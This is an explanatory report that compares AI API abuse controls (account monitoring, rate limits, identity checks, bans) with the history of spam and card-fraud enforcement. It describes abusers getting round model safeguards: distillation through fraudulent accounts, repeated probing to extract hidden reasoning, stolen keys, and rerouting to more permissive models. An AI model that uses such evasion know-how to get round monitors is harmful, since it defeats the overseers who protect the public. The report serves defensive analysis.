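# What Decades of Spam and Fraud Enforcement Predict About Policing AI API Abuse

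## What is being policed, and why compare it with spam and fraud?

Companies that develop large AI models offer them through chat apps and also sell access through an application programming interface, or model API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Most customers use the API to write code, run a business or do research. A few use it to defraud people, break into computers, copy the model's abilities into a rival product or, at worst, work towards a weapon. The companies try to stop this abuse by monitoring accounts, limiting their use, checking who owns them and banning offenders. Email providers, card networks and social platforms have used the same tools for decades against spammers and fraudsters, who changed their methods whenever a tool began to work.

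### How companies sell access

An API customer opens an account and creates a key, a secret string of characters that the customer's software attaches to every request. Anthropic's *API overview* describes this arrangement for the Claude models, where the key identifies the customer's organisation and every response includes one identifier for the request and another for the organisation. Anyone who holds the key can make requests that are billed to the account, so keys are worth stealing.

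Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that is on average slightly shorter than a word. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million received. A 1,000-token request with an answer of the same length therefore costs just under five cents. A million such exchanges cost $48,000, so anyone who needs millions of them has a reason to charge them to someone else's card.

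Many people who use a model never deal with its developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud platforms, where the cloud company's own systems handle login and billing. Anthropic operates some of these services itself, while Amazon and Google operate others. Another firm may build a tutoring app that calls the model with the firm's own API key. Thousands of pupils can then use the model through one account, which the developer records as a single customer.

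There can therefore be several answers to the question of who is using the model. *Spam and Online Fraud*, a chapter of a textbook on keeping abuse off online services, distinguishes the link between a user and an account from the link between an account and a real person. A stolen key breaks the first link, because a stranger is now using the owner's account, and a false name at sign-up breaks the second.

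### How much use the abuse needs

For judging account controls, it is more useful to sort misuse by how much use the abuser needs than by subject. An account that sends a million requests gives the company far more chances to notice it than one that sends ten. Sorting by subject is natural, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does so, under seven headings that include fraud, hacking, surveillance and biology.

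**Bulk abuse** only works if the abuser gets a great many answers. It includes unauthorised resale, mass scam text and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, Anthropic found an app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly ninety per person. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured was bigger still, with more than 151 million exchanges in about three months.

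Scam networks existed long before language models, and some now use the models to do the same work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work more efficient and error-free. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages sound more engaging and less obviously foreign.

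**Sustained abuse** requires one operator to keep access over many sessions, and hacking is the main example. In one case Anthropic investigated, data thieves stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The traffic ran under a legitimate company's name. The same circle of criminals went from first access to bulk data theft at one software firm within hours, so a company that takes days to react may be too late to stop a particular theft but still cut the campaign short.

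**Rare but severe misuse** needs only a few answers from a model and could do very great harm. The nearest documented cases come from biology, and they are ambiguous. In one, a user had a Claude model draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposed experiments aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in these cases meant harm. The case is evidence that a user can get expert help with very little use of a model, but not that anyone was running a weapons programme.

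Real accounts do not always fit one class. The account behind the smallpox-family application was a relay, an unauthorised reseller that forwards its customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. It served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. The account as a whole was bulk abuse, but the hour that mattered most was a small fraction of its traffic. Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which combined a severe subject with sustained use. People often use a model far more than their purpose requires, which gives the company more evidence.

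### The four controls

**Monitoring** means looking for misuse and acting on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which is to detect attempts to reach dangerous capabilities and respond before the person can use them to cause severe harm. Detection can use classifiers (programs that score how likely a text is to be harmful), signals from inside the model, or human review. The simplest systems judge one request at a time, while account-level monitoring judges an account by its whole pattern of use. The dating apps show why a company would want account-level monitoring, because the studio's instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-playing product and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. Cross-account detection looks for accounts run by the same operator by comparing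 payment details, timing, network addresses or requests. All of this needs records. Anthropic, for example, keeps traffic to its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers.

**Rate limits** cap how much one account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets maximum requests and tokens per minute, and monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. New customers may start below the lowest tier until they build up a history, and the company says these low starting limits help prevent fraud and abuse. Limits also share out scarce computing capacity, so a company would have them even without abusers. At the Fable price, $500 buys about 10,000 exchanges of the size described above, which is very few for a distillation campaign but plenty for a person who needs a few answers.

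**Know-your-customer checks**, or KYC, take their name from banking. They establish who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it will do with the service. Model companies can ask for identification when something looks wrong. Anthropic can require it from accounts that show signs of unauthorised resale or of operating from a country it does not serve, and it bans those that fail. Companies can also require identification for access to a stronger product. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work is hindered by Fable's safeguards can apply to verification programmes to have those safeguards adjusted. Shah and colleagues propose more generally that dangerous capabilities be open only to vetted users and uses. Getting past a check of the first kind means overcoming suspicion, while the second requires an abuser to pass as a genuine laboratory or security team.

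**Bans** close the account, and its keys stop working. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes banning accounts after detection, investigation and, where the evidence allows, a judgement about who was responsible. The company then uses what it learned to update its classifiers and policies, and shares some of it with governments and partners. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset for which it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. A banned operator may have other accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator was back within days.

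### Why spam and fraud are the comparison

Email services, card networks, social platforms and model APIs each serve millions of strangers. OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers had built with its products and that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute. It later reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute, which is too much for any staff to read.

The abusers are comparatively few. According to *Spam and Online Fraud*, a few hundred groups account for more than 80 percent of spam. It is reasonable to presume that a few groups are also responsible for most abuse of model APIs, but the 832 banned accounts can't confirm this because they are a selection from which no rate can be calculated. Accounts are also easy to obtain in large numbers, at least for an organised buyer. Anthropic traced one AI laboratory's covert traffic to 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

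Abusers also watch what gets blocked and adapt. Spammers answered each advance in filtering with a new technique. Similarly, a laboratory that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning for distillation sent more than twelve thousand trial requests, each built differently. Most failed, and the laboratory based a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

Much of this abuse is done for money. *Spam and Online Fraud* concludes that once people can make money from a type of abuse, the number who attempt it rises by orders of magnitude. In three months of 2024, Facebook removed 730 million pieces of spam and 10.5 million pieces of terrorist content. These figures count only what Facebook caught, so they give a rough ratio of what people posted, but differences in detection alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. People can also make money from bulk abuse of model APIs.

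Email spam, payment fraud and fake accounts on social platforms each resemble a different part of AI API abuse. Email has the longest history of filters and senders adapting to each other, but sending an email costs almost nothing, whereas a model API charges for every request. Payment fraud is closer in this respect, because many API abusers also use stolen cards and credentials to avoid paying. Social platforms have had to close fake accounts while abusers could buy more.

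The history of spam and fraud enforcement is a poor guide where the earlier abuse needed many messages or accounts and API abuse does not. A control that makes each message or account less profitable does little to stop someone who needs only one good answer. The history is also a poor guide where blocked users have an alternative that spammers lacked, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

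### What counts as success

Companies often report how many accounts they have banned, but this is a weak measure of success because an operator who replaces each banned account with ten new ones pushes the count up as those are banned too. A control should be judged by whether it reduced total harm, raised the abuser's costs, or only moved the abuse elsewhere.

Raising abusers' costs can be very valuable even when the abuse continues. The relevant measure is replacement cost, the money and time an abuser needs to restore what enforcement took away. Doubling it may drive out a reseller on thin margins, but probably not a state laboratory. Displacement, in which abuse moves to another method, target or supplier, may leave the public no safer. Every control also produces false positives, the legitimate users or actions that a company wrongly treats as abusive.

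Two of the biology cases give different results on this test. The bird-flu researcher could not get past the filters on Anthropic's stronger models and used its weakest ones instead, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help. If that is right, the filters reduced harm, though Anthropic is assessing its own controls. The filters worked on content and did not require knowing who the customer was. The operator of the virologists' platform lost its accounts, returned within days, and then rerouted biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. That case would count as a success in a tally of bans, but it looks much more like displacement of harm than a reduction.

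When abuse falls at one provider, the abusers may have quit or moved to another provider, and one company's records are seldom enough to tell which. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers rarely keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different points in an operation.

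## What reduced email spam, and how did spammers respond?

Large email providers have kept most spam out of people's inboxes since the mid-2000s, but spam still made up 44.99 percent of the world's email in 2025, according to *Spam and phishing in 2025*, an annual report by the cybersecurity company Kaspersky. The amount of spam people see and the amount spammers send need to be measured separately, because a defence can greatly reduce one without changing the other.

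Email was easy to abuse from the start. *Spam and Online Fraud* explains that engineers defined its basic protocol in 1982 with almost no security features. A sender can write any address in the "From" line, but the receiving server can see the network address of the machine that connects to it, and early defences relied on that address.

### Blocking addresses

An **address blocklist** is a shared list of network addresses that have recently sent spam. A mail server checks each machine that tries to connect against the list and refuses the listed ones before accepting a message. The list's maintainers find these addresses with spamtraps, which are mailboxes that no real person uses, so almost anything they receive is spam. Blocking at this stage takes few resources. Some of the internet providers interviewed for the US Federal Trade Commission's report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement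 of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), were refusing more than 80 percent of email traffic at the point of connection.

Spammers responded by infecting home and office computers with malware and sending spam from them. They joined these computers into botnets, networks that one operator controls remotely. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, attribute the rise of large botnets to blocklists, which had made addresses known to send spam useless. In 2004, the FTC collected estimates that hijacked computers sent 60 to 80 percent of spam.

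A botnet also spreads the mail across many machines. In one pharmacy campaign on the Storm botnet, 31,348 machines handled 347.6 million messages over 26 days, or about 11,000 each. Spammers who rent servers spread their mail across many addresses, so each address may send too little for anyone to notice. This is called snowshoe spamming, because a snowshoe spreads weight over a wide area.

Even so, 81 percent of the 40,864 Storm machines that Kanich and colleagues checked appeared at some point on a blocklist that held 4 to 6 million addresses at a time. Most of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. Among those listed later, the median delay was an hour and a half. Storm could keep sending spam because it had plenty of machines and because many mail servers, most of them small, had no effective defence.

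To reduce spam from hijacked machines on their own networks, some internet providers also stopped customers' computers from connecting directly to outside mail servers and capped how much email each customer could send. One provider told the FTC that, with both measures in place, this spam fell almost to zero on its network. That provider was policing its own account holders, much as an AI company does. But the world had more than 10,000 internet providers, and the FTC expected spammers to keep using hijacked machines unless all of them did the same.

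### Scoring the words

Email providers also examined the text of messages. A **Bayesian filter**, named after a theorem for updating a probability as evidence comes in, starts with two collections of old messages, one of spam and one of ordinary mail. It counts how often each word appears in each collection and divides one frequency by the other to give the word a weight. These invented figures show the calculation:

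| Word | Share of spam that contains it | Share of ordinary mail that contains it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 4% | 0.1% | 40 |
| discount | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 |

If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a new message is spam are 1 to 1 before the filter examines it. The filter multiplies those odds by the weight of each word it finds. For a message with all three words, 40 × 5 × 0.25 gives odds of 50 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent. If the provider's threshold is 95 percent, the message goes to the junk folder. Multiplying the weights treats the words as independent of each other, which is false, but the method sorts mail well enough in practice.

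Spammers began to pad their messages with innocent words to lower the filter's odds that a message was spam. Two more words with the same weight as "Thursday" cut those odds to about 3 to 1, a probability of 76 percent, and the message gets through. But spammers seldom know which words are typical of a particular person's mail, which limits how well padding works. Once users report the padded messages, the filter updates its word counts and the padding stops helping.

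Other spammers put the sales pitch in a picture, so the filter had no words to count. Providers learned to recognise the pictures, and the trick went in and out of use. When the average size of a spam message grew by 30 percent in late March 2010, Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) attributed the growth to image spam, which had probably returned because reusable picture templates made new campaigns quicker to start.

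Filters can also block exact copies of a known spam message, so spammers began varying the text. Storm's operators gave each machine a template and lists of words, which it used to assemble a different message for every recipient. Attackers still vary what they send, and Google reports that 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

The large providers' filters stopped nearly all of the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the botnet's mailing lists and checked where the messages ended up. About one in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, so they are too limited to rank the three services.

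### Proving who sent a message

Blocklists and filters leave the sender anonymous. In 2005, the FTC thought the most promising remedy was for receivers to verify which domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) a message came from and to track how each domain behaved. Three standards now let receivers verify the domain.

With **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiver checks the connecting server against the list. With **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies using a key the domain's owner has published. A message can pass both checks for one domain while the "From" line shows another. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed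 SPF or DKIM. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three checks without forging anything. Authentication is useful mainly because it makes **domain reputation** reliable. Receivers can record how much mail a domain sends and how many people complain about it, but they can trust that record only if others can't forge the domain's name.

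Spammers get around a bad reputation by buying new domains or by sending through a service with a good reputation. Domains are cheap, and Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025) counted nearly 20 million that criminals had used for spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) or malware. Bulk registration for criminal purposes had risen by 177 percent. Kaspersky (2026) describes an example of the second method, in which fraudsters created organisations on OpenAI's platform and used its team-invitation feature to send scam messages. The invitations came from genuine OpenAI addresses, so checking the sender's domain gave no warning.

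Authentication remained optional for years, and many senders did not use it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require it of bulk senders, which for Gmail means anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)* (2026). These senders must use all three standards, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer service in 2025. In November 2025 Gmail began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules, according to Leave Me Alone, which sells inbox-cleaning software.

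The complaint limit is probably the hardest of these rules for spammers to meet, because it depends on how strangers react to their messages. Spammers can try to stay under the 5,000-message threshold by dividing their mail among many domains. The surge in bulk domain registration is consistent with this tactic, although Interisle's figures also cover phishing and malware, and the surge could have other causes. So far the rules have had no visible effect on the amount of spam sent. The 2025 spam share of 44.99 percent is close to the older estimate of 45.6 percent in *Spam and Online Fraud*.

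### Why one sale in 12 million messages could pay

Spammers could afford to lose nearly all their messages because sending them cost so little. Kanich and colleagues measured the economics by taking over a small part of the Storm botnet's traffic. Storm's operators passed their orders through intermediary machines. Any infected computer that could be reached from outside automatically took on that role. The researchers infected eight machines of their own and changed the spam links in the orders passing through them, so that the links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The botnet would have sent the same messages without the researchers' involvement.

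| Pharmacy campaign, March and April 2008 | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The researchers counted one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The copied site returned an error at checkout, so they had to assume that the 28 buyers would have paid. The goods in their baskets came to $2,731.88.

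The Storm botnet's drug spam brought in about $7.86 per million messages. The spammer would probably have had to give half of this to the business that supplied the drugs, leaving about $3.93. According to anecdotal reports, hiring someone to send a million messages cost a little under $80, so anyone who paid that would have lost most of the money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably selling the drugs themselves, using a botnet they had already built, so that sending another million messages cost them almost nothing.

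The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity. If so, the whole campaign would have earned about $7,000 a day, and about $3.5 million in a year if the operators had sent at the same rate throughout. Half of that would easily pay for the two or three good programmers the researchers guessed it took to maintain the botnet. The estimate rests on 28 sales, so it could be far off, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns.

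If a better filter halves the number of messages that get through, a spammer with spare capacity can send twice as many. But margins were thin, and an extra cost of $4 per million messages would have wiped out the Storm campaign's profit. This is why some researchers proposed making the sender's computer perform a small calculation for each message, and why others later looked at the banks that handled spammers' payments. A million short exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2 cost $48,000 at list price, about 12,000 times what the Storm campaign earned from a million messages, so API abusers who pay for their own use need to earn far more from each request than spammers did.

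### What happened when McColo went offline

Operators controlled the largest botnets through a small number of servers, and in 2008 several had those servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, writes that complaints had achieved little. The two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November, after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. The infected machines in six major botnets lost contact with their controllers and stopped sending spam.

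Spam fell by 70 percent according to Google's *2008* (2009), and by about 60 percent according to Spamhaus, which maintains blocklists. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought that the low figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past blocklists. Clayton also found that, at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, spam caught by blocklists fell proportionately more than total spam. Much of the spam that disappeared would never have reached an inbox at a provider that used blocklists.

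The shutdown left the machines infected, and when McColo briefly regained a connection, they started sending spam again until another company cut it off a few hours later. The operators soon found other ways to control them or built new botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) dates the first increase in spam to two weeks after the shutdown. Volume was 156 percent above its low point by late January and back to its old level by the second half of March, as Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported. If volume rose steadily over those four months, the two companies' decisions prevented about as much spam as spammers had previously sent in six weeks, which is a large but temporary benefit.

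Later shutdowns achieved less. Spam recovered within a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and within two days after Real Host did. These companies may have mattered less to spammers than McColo had, but spammers had also adapted. Google suspected they were building sturdier botnets and running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host.

Security teams then attacked the botnets themselves. They crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and shut down or disrupted several others. Spam volume fell by 12 percent between the last quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010, but was still 6 percent higher than a year earlier, when spammers were recovering from the loss of McColo. Google concluded that a spammer who loses one botnet buys, rents or builds another.

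### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

The United States also tried to deter spammers by law. The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, allows unsolicited commercial email but requires honest headers and subject lines, a physical address and a working way to opt out. In the first two years, the federal government, states and internet providers brought more than 50 cases under it.

The FTC judged the act effective, partly because legitimate businesses obeyed it. Its staff tested 100 leading online retailers and found that 89 percent honoured requests to opt out, but these retailers were not the main source of spam. The FTC also found that less spam was reaching inboxes. In its report, it attributed this to better anti-spam technology, and in a public statement it gave some of the credit to law enforcement as well.

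Academic evaluations were less favourable. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, analysed 2.07 million spam messages that bait addresses received between 1998 and 2008. He found no observable change in the amount of spam, or in how much of it came from American addresses, when the law took effect. Compliance with one of the three requirements he tested went down. Kigerl also cites a small study in which 14.3 percent of spam complied with the law six months after it took effect and only 5.7 percent did after two years.

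A later study, *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), used 5.5 million messages to compare spam with enforcement month by month. Kigerl found less spam in the months after more trials and convictions, and less when spammers spent more days in detention. Fines made no difference, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. These are correlations, and more news reports of detentions were associated with more spam, not less. Kigerl suggests that short detentions made the punishment look trivial, but that is a guess. The two studies are compatible if the law itself changed little and prosecuting people under it helped somewhat. An AI company can close an account, which is a much weaker penalty than prison and probably works more like a fine.

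### Spam sent and spam seen

By 2004, much of the spam that was sent already went unseen. AOL, then one of the largest email providers, told its members that they had received 75 percent less spam that year than the year before, even though spam rose from about 60 to 80 percent of all email over the same period, according to figures from the filtering company MessageLabs that Kigerl cites. Spam's share had fallen to 65 percent by July 2005, according to MessageLabs figures cited by the FTC. Better filtering may even increase the amount of spam sent, since Kanich and colleagues say that content filters forced spammers to send more.

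The gap is wider now. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day, and more than 99.9 percent of all spam, phishing and malware. If both figures describe the same mail, no more than about 14 million unwanted messages a day get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would see one roughly every six months. The real number is probably higher, since Google can count only the spam it eventually recognises, but even at ten times that rate, filtering would still be what makes email usable.

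Spammers are still active. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025, slightly more than in 2024.

### What email providers had in their favour

Most people's email goes through a few large companies. In 2005 nine providers held more than 60 percent of American consumer accounts, and today Gmail has so many users that Google can set terms for bulk senders everywhere. A spammer who can't get mail into Gmail loses access to its users, and no other provider can offer access to them. A banned API customer, by contrast, can often switch to another company's model.

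Users also help email providers for free by reporting spam, which was the first kind of online abuse that people could report. Providers use these reports to train filters on fresh examples and to calculate a complaint rate for each sending domain. There are too many reports for staff to read, so Google uses a language model to review them. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that this model reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day as before and helps Gmail block 20 percent more spam.

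People report spam because they are its targets. They want the filter to work, and they can usually find wrongly filtered messages in the junk folder. In most API abuse, the same person sends the request and receives the answer. A reseller's customers don't want to lose their supply, and a laboratory copying a model will not report itself. The 25,000 people who talked to the fake dating personas had reason to complain, but they had no account with Anthropic and probably did not know that its model was involved. Victims like these are more likely to complain to an app store, a bank or the police, and the AI company may never hear of it.

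## What did payment fraud controls achieve, and where did fraud move?

Fraud on British payment cards fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent between 2016 and 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which the banking trade body compiles from its members' records. Spending grew, so losses in pounds fell by only 4 percent. Fraudsters also took more money by persuading people to send it to them, and controls that look for stolen cards do not stop payments the real customer wants to make.

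### How a bank scores a card payment

When someone pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which has a second or two to approve or refuse it. In that time, the issuing bank runs the details through a statistical model it has trained on past genuine and fraudulent payments. The model produces a score that the bank can treat as the probability of fraud. The score depends on the amount, the type of shop, the country, the device used for an online purchase, and the card's recent use. For example, three small purchases at unfamiliar websites within ten minutes suggest that someone is testing stolen card details, even if each purchase looks ordinary by itself.

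The bank then has to choose how high the probability of fraud must be before it interrupts a payment, and that threshold should depend on the amount. Suppose, for illustration, that interrupting a genuine customer costs £2 in staff time and abandoned purchases, and that interrupting a fraudulent payment always stops the fraud. If p is the probability of fraud and A is the amount, the bank gains by interrupting when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × £2. For a £900 payment, that happens once p exceeds about 0.2 percent. For a £40 payment, p has to reach nearly 5 percent. A payment with a 1 percent chance of being fraudulent would go through at £40 but be interrupted at £900, which gives fraudsters a reason to keep their purchases small.

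Refusing every suspicious payment would anger many honest customers, because fraud is rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus three neighbours. It counts about 17 million fraudulent card payments among 111 billion in 2024, or one in 6,500. Banks therefore often use a **step-up check** instead, in which the customer confirms the payment in the bank's app or enters a one-time passcode sent to their phone.

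If a fraudulent payment gets through, the cardholder usually notices it on a statement and complains. The bank refunds the cardholder and can reclaim the money from the shop's bank, which normally takes it from the shop. This reversal is called a **chargeback**. The bank also learns from it, typically within weeks, that its model gave a fraudulent payment too low a score, and can use the example in the next round of training.

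Chargebacks are an imperfect record of fraud. Some cardholders dispute purchases they really made. When a bank refuses a payment outright, it may never learn whether it was genuine. Step-up checks fill part of this gap, since most genuine customers pass them, but a fraudster who has tricked a customer into revealing the passcode also passes.

British banks stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025 and failed to stop £595 million. They stopped 69 percent of attempts by value, up from 61 percent in 2016. The real improvement could be smaller, because each time a fraudster retries a blocked card, it may add to the amount counted as stopped.

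### What chips did at the till

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless for the next one. UK Finance credits chips with a fall in counterfeit fraud that began in 2008. But chip cards still carry a stripe, and criminals can use a copy of it in countries where machines do not yet require the chip. Each country that adopted chips therefore also protected British cards.

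| Fraud on UK cards | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3m | £360.5m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1.44m | 2.13m | 3.20m |
| Remote purchases, average loss | £300 | £169 | £132 |

In a remote purchase, the buyer types card details into a website or reads them out over the phone, so the chip isn't used. In one common type of fraud, a criminal sets up a fake shop on social media. When a customer orders something, the criminal buys it from a real retailer with stolen card details and keeps the customer's payment. Remote purchases already made up 70 percent of British card fraud losses in 2016. Since then, the number of cases has more than doubled, while the total loss has hardly changed.

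Across the EEA in 2024, remote payments accounted for 28 percent of card spending and 83 percent of card fraud by value. Fraud cost 9.1 cents per €100 spent remotely and 0.7 cents per €100 spent in person.

The United States moved to chips in 2015, with worse results. A 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City briefing on debit cards found that counterfeit fraud per dollar fell between 2015 and 2021 on smaller networks but not on the Visa and Mastercard type, where it still cost 8.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2023. All in-person fraud on those networks cost 14.2 cents per $100, about 20 times the European rate. American terminals probably kept accepting magnetic stripes for longer, though the briefing does not test this or any other explanation. Fraud with lost or stolen cards, which chips alone don't prevent because they verify the card and not the person holding it, also rose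 on both kinds of network.

Remote fraud per dollar also rose, but it had been rising since 2011, four years before the chips arrived. The chips can't have caused that early increase, and online shopping was giving fraudsters new opportunities in any case. The usual account, that chips pushed fraud from stores to the internet, is therefore only partly right. Fraudsters who lost the counterfeit business could move online, but many others would have done so anyway.

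### From stolen passwords to persuasion

EU law requires **strong customer authentication** for most electronic payments. The customer must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a phone. For a remote payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

Banks and other payment firms may skip the check for some payments, including small contactless purchases and remote payments that they score as low-risk. A firm can use the low-risk exemption only if its fraud rate is low. It bears the loss if an exempted payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it has a direct financial interest in scoring payments accurately.

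The evidence that the check works is good but indirect. Within the EEA, card payments made without it had twice the fraud rate of those made with it in 2024. When the shop's bank was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, the rate was three times as high without it. But banks choose which payments to check, so the two groups differ in other ways. Among bank transfers, the checked ones have the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the exemptions, which cover safe transfers such as those between a customer's own accounts.

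Fraudsters responded by both defeating and avoiding the check. In Britain, which uses similar checks, they trick customers into revealing passcodes, then use the passcodes to add the stolen cards to digital wallets. UK Finance reports that passcodes have still reduced the average loss per case. Fraudsters now steal smaller amounts from more people, as expected from the threshold arithmetic.

Criminals can get around these controls by persuading the victim to make the payment. In an **authorised payment scam**, the real customer logs in from their usual device, passes every check and sends the money to a criminal. Across the EEA, manipulation of the payer accounted for 65 percent of bank transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74 percent in 2024. Total bank transfer fraud rose by 24 percent to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that fraud by manipulation grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion,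 while all other bank transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

British losses from criminals breaking into bank accounts fell from £197.3 million in 2020 to £104.4 million in 2025. Losses from authorised scams rose by much more over the same period, from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. Some of the same criminals probably switched methods, but we can't tell from national totals how many did.

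Fraudsters also moved from one kind of authorised scam to another. In 2020, more than half of authorised scam losses came from diverting a payment the victim meant to make to someone else, such as by sending a home buyer false account details for their solicitor. British banks now compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, which exposes many such diversions. By 2025, diversions caused just under a quarter of losses. Most of the rest came from fake sellers, investments and romances, where the account name may match exactly what the victim expects.

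Of these, investment scams caused the largest total losses, at nearly £15,000 per case. Romance scammers took an average of 9.7 payments from each victim. They often start with small sums to build trust, which makes a scoring model less likely to flag the later, larger payments as unusual.

### Did total losses fall?

| Fraud | Period | In money | Per 100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cards | 2016 to 2025 | £618m to £595m | 8.4p to 5.7p |
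| UK payments, including authorised scams | 2020 to 2025 | £1,205m to £1,280m | – |
| EEA payments | 2023 to 2024 | up 17%, to €4.2bn | about 0.2 cents in both years |
| US debit cards, larger banks | 2011 to 2023 | – | 7.8 to 17.6 cents |

The British card figures are the most encouraging. The fraud rate fell by a third in nine years, while card spending rose by roughly 40 percent. Total British losses, including authorised scams, have risen by 6 percent since 2020, but prices rose by much more, so losses fell in real terms. However, the number of cases rose by a third, and in each one somebody has to report the fraud, replace a card or recover from a deception.

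The European fraud rate may appear stable despite a fairly large change, because the EBA and ECB round it to a single digit. The rate also combines cards with bank transfers, which include very large payments between companies. For cards alone, fraud cost 3.3 cents per €100 in 2024.

The American figures come from a Federal Reserve survey, as summarised in *Fed report* (2025) by ICBA, a trade association of community banks. The fraud rate more than doubled while the country replaced its cards and terminals. Debit cards may have become riskier because people used them more online, where fraud rates are higher, but chips did not make debit payments safer overall.

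A company can therefore improve its controls while the total harm grows. This matters for model APIs because their traffic is growing much faster than card spending. OpenAI's API traffic, for example, grew to about two and a half times its earlier level between two of the company's reports. If abuse had fallen by half as a share of that traffic, total abuse would still have risen by a quarter.

### Who pays for fraud

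Before the United States moved to chip cards, the bank that issued a card usually covered counterfeit fraud at the till. In October 2015 the major card networks introduced a **liability shift**, which assigns the cost of fraud to whichever side failed to install the better technology. If a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips, the loss now fell on the shop's side. The networks couldn't force every shop to buy a new terminal, but the rule gave shops a financial reason to do so.

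Shifting the cost of fraud to another party does not always reduce fraud. Merchants bore 49.9 percent of American debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from 46.9 percent in 2021, while the banks' share fell from 33.4 to 28.3 percent, which leaves about 22 percent for cardholders in 2023. The merchant and bank figures come from the Federal Reserve, as cited in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, a lobbying document from the Merchants Payments Coalition. On the smaller debit networks, merchants' losses from remote fraud more than doubled per dollar over the same two years, according to the Kansas City Fed. Merchants had a strong incentive to stop this fraud but evidently could not do so alone.

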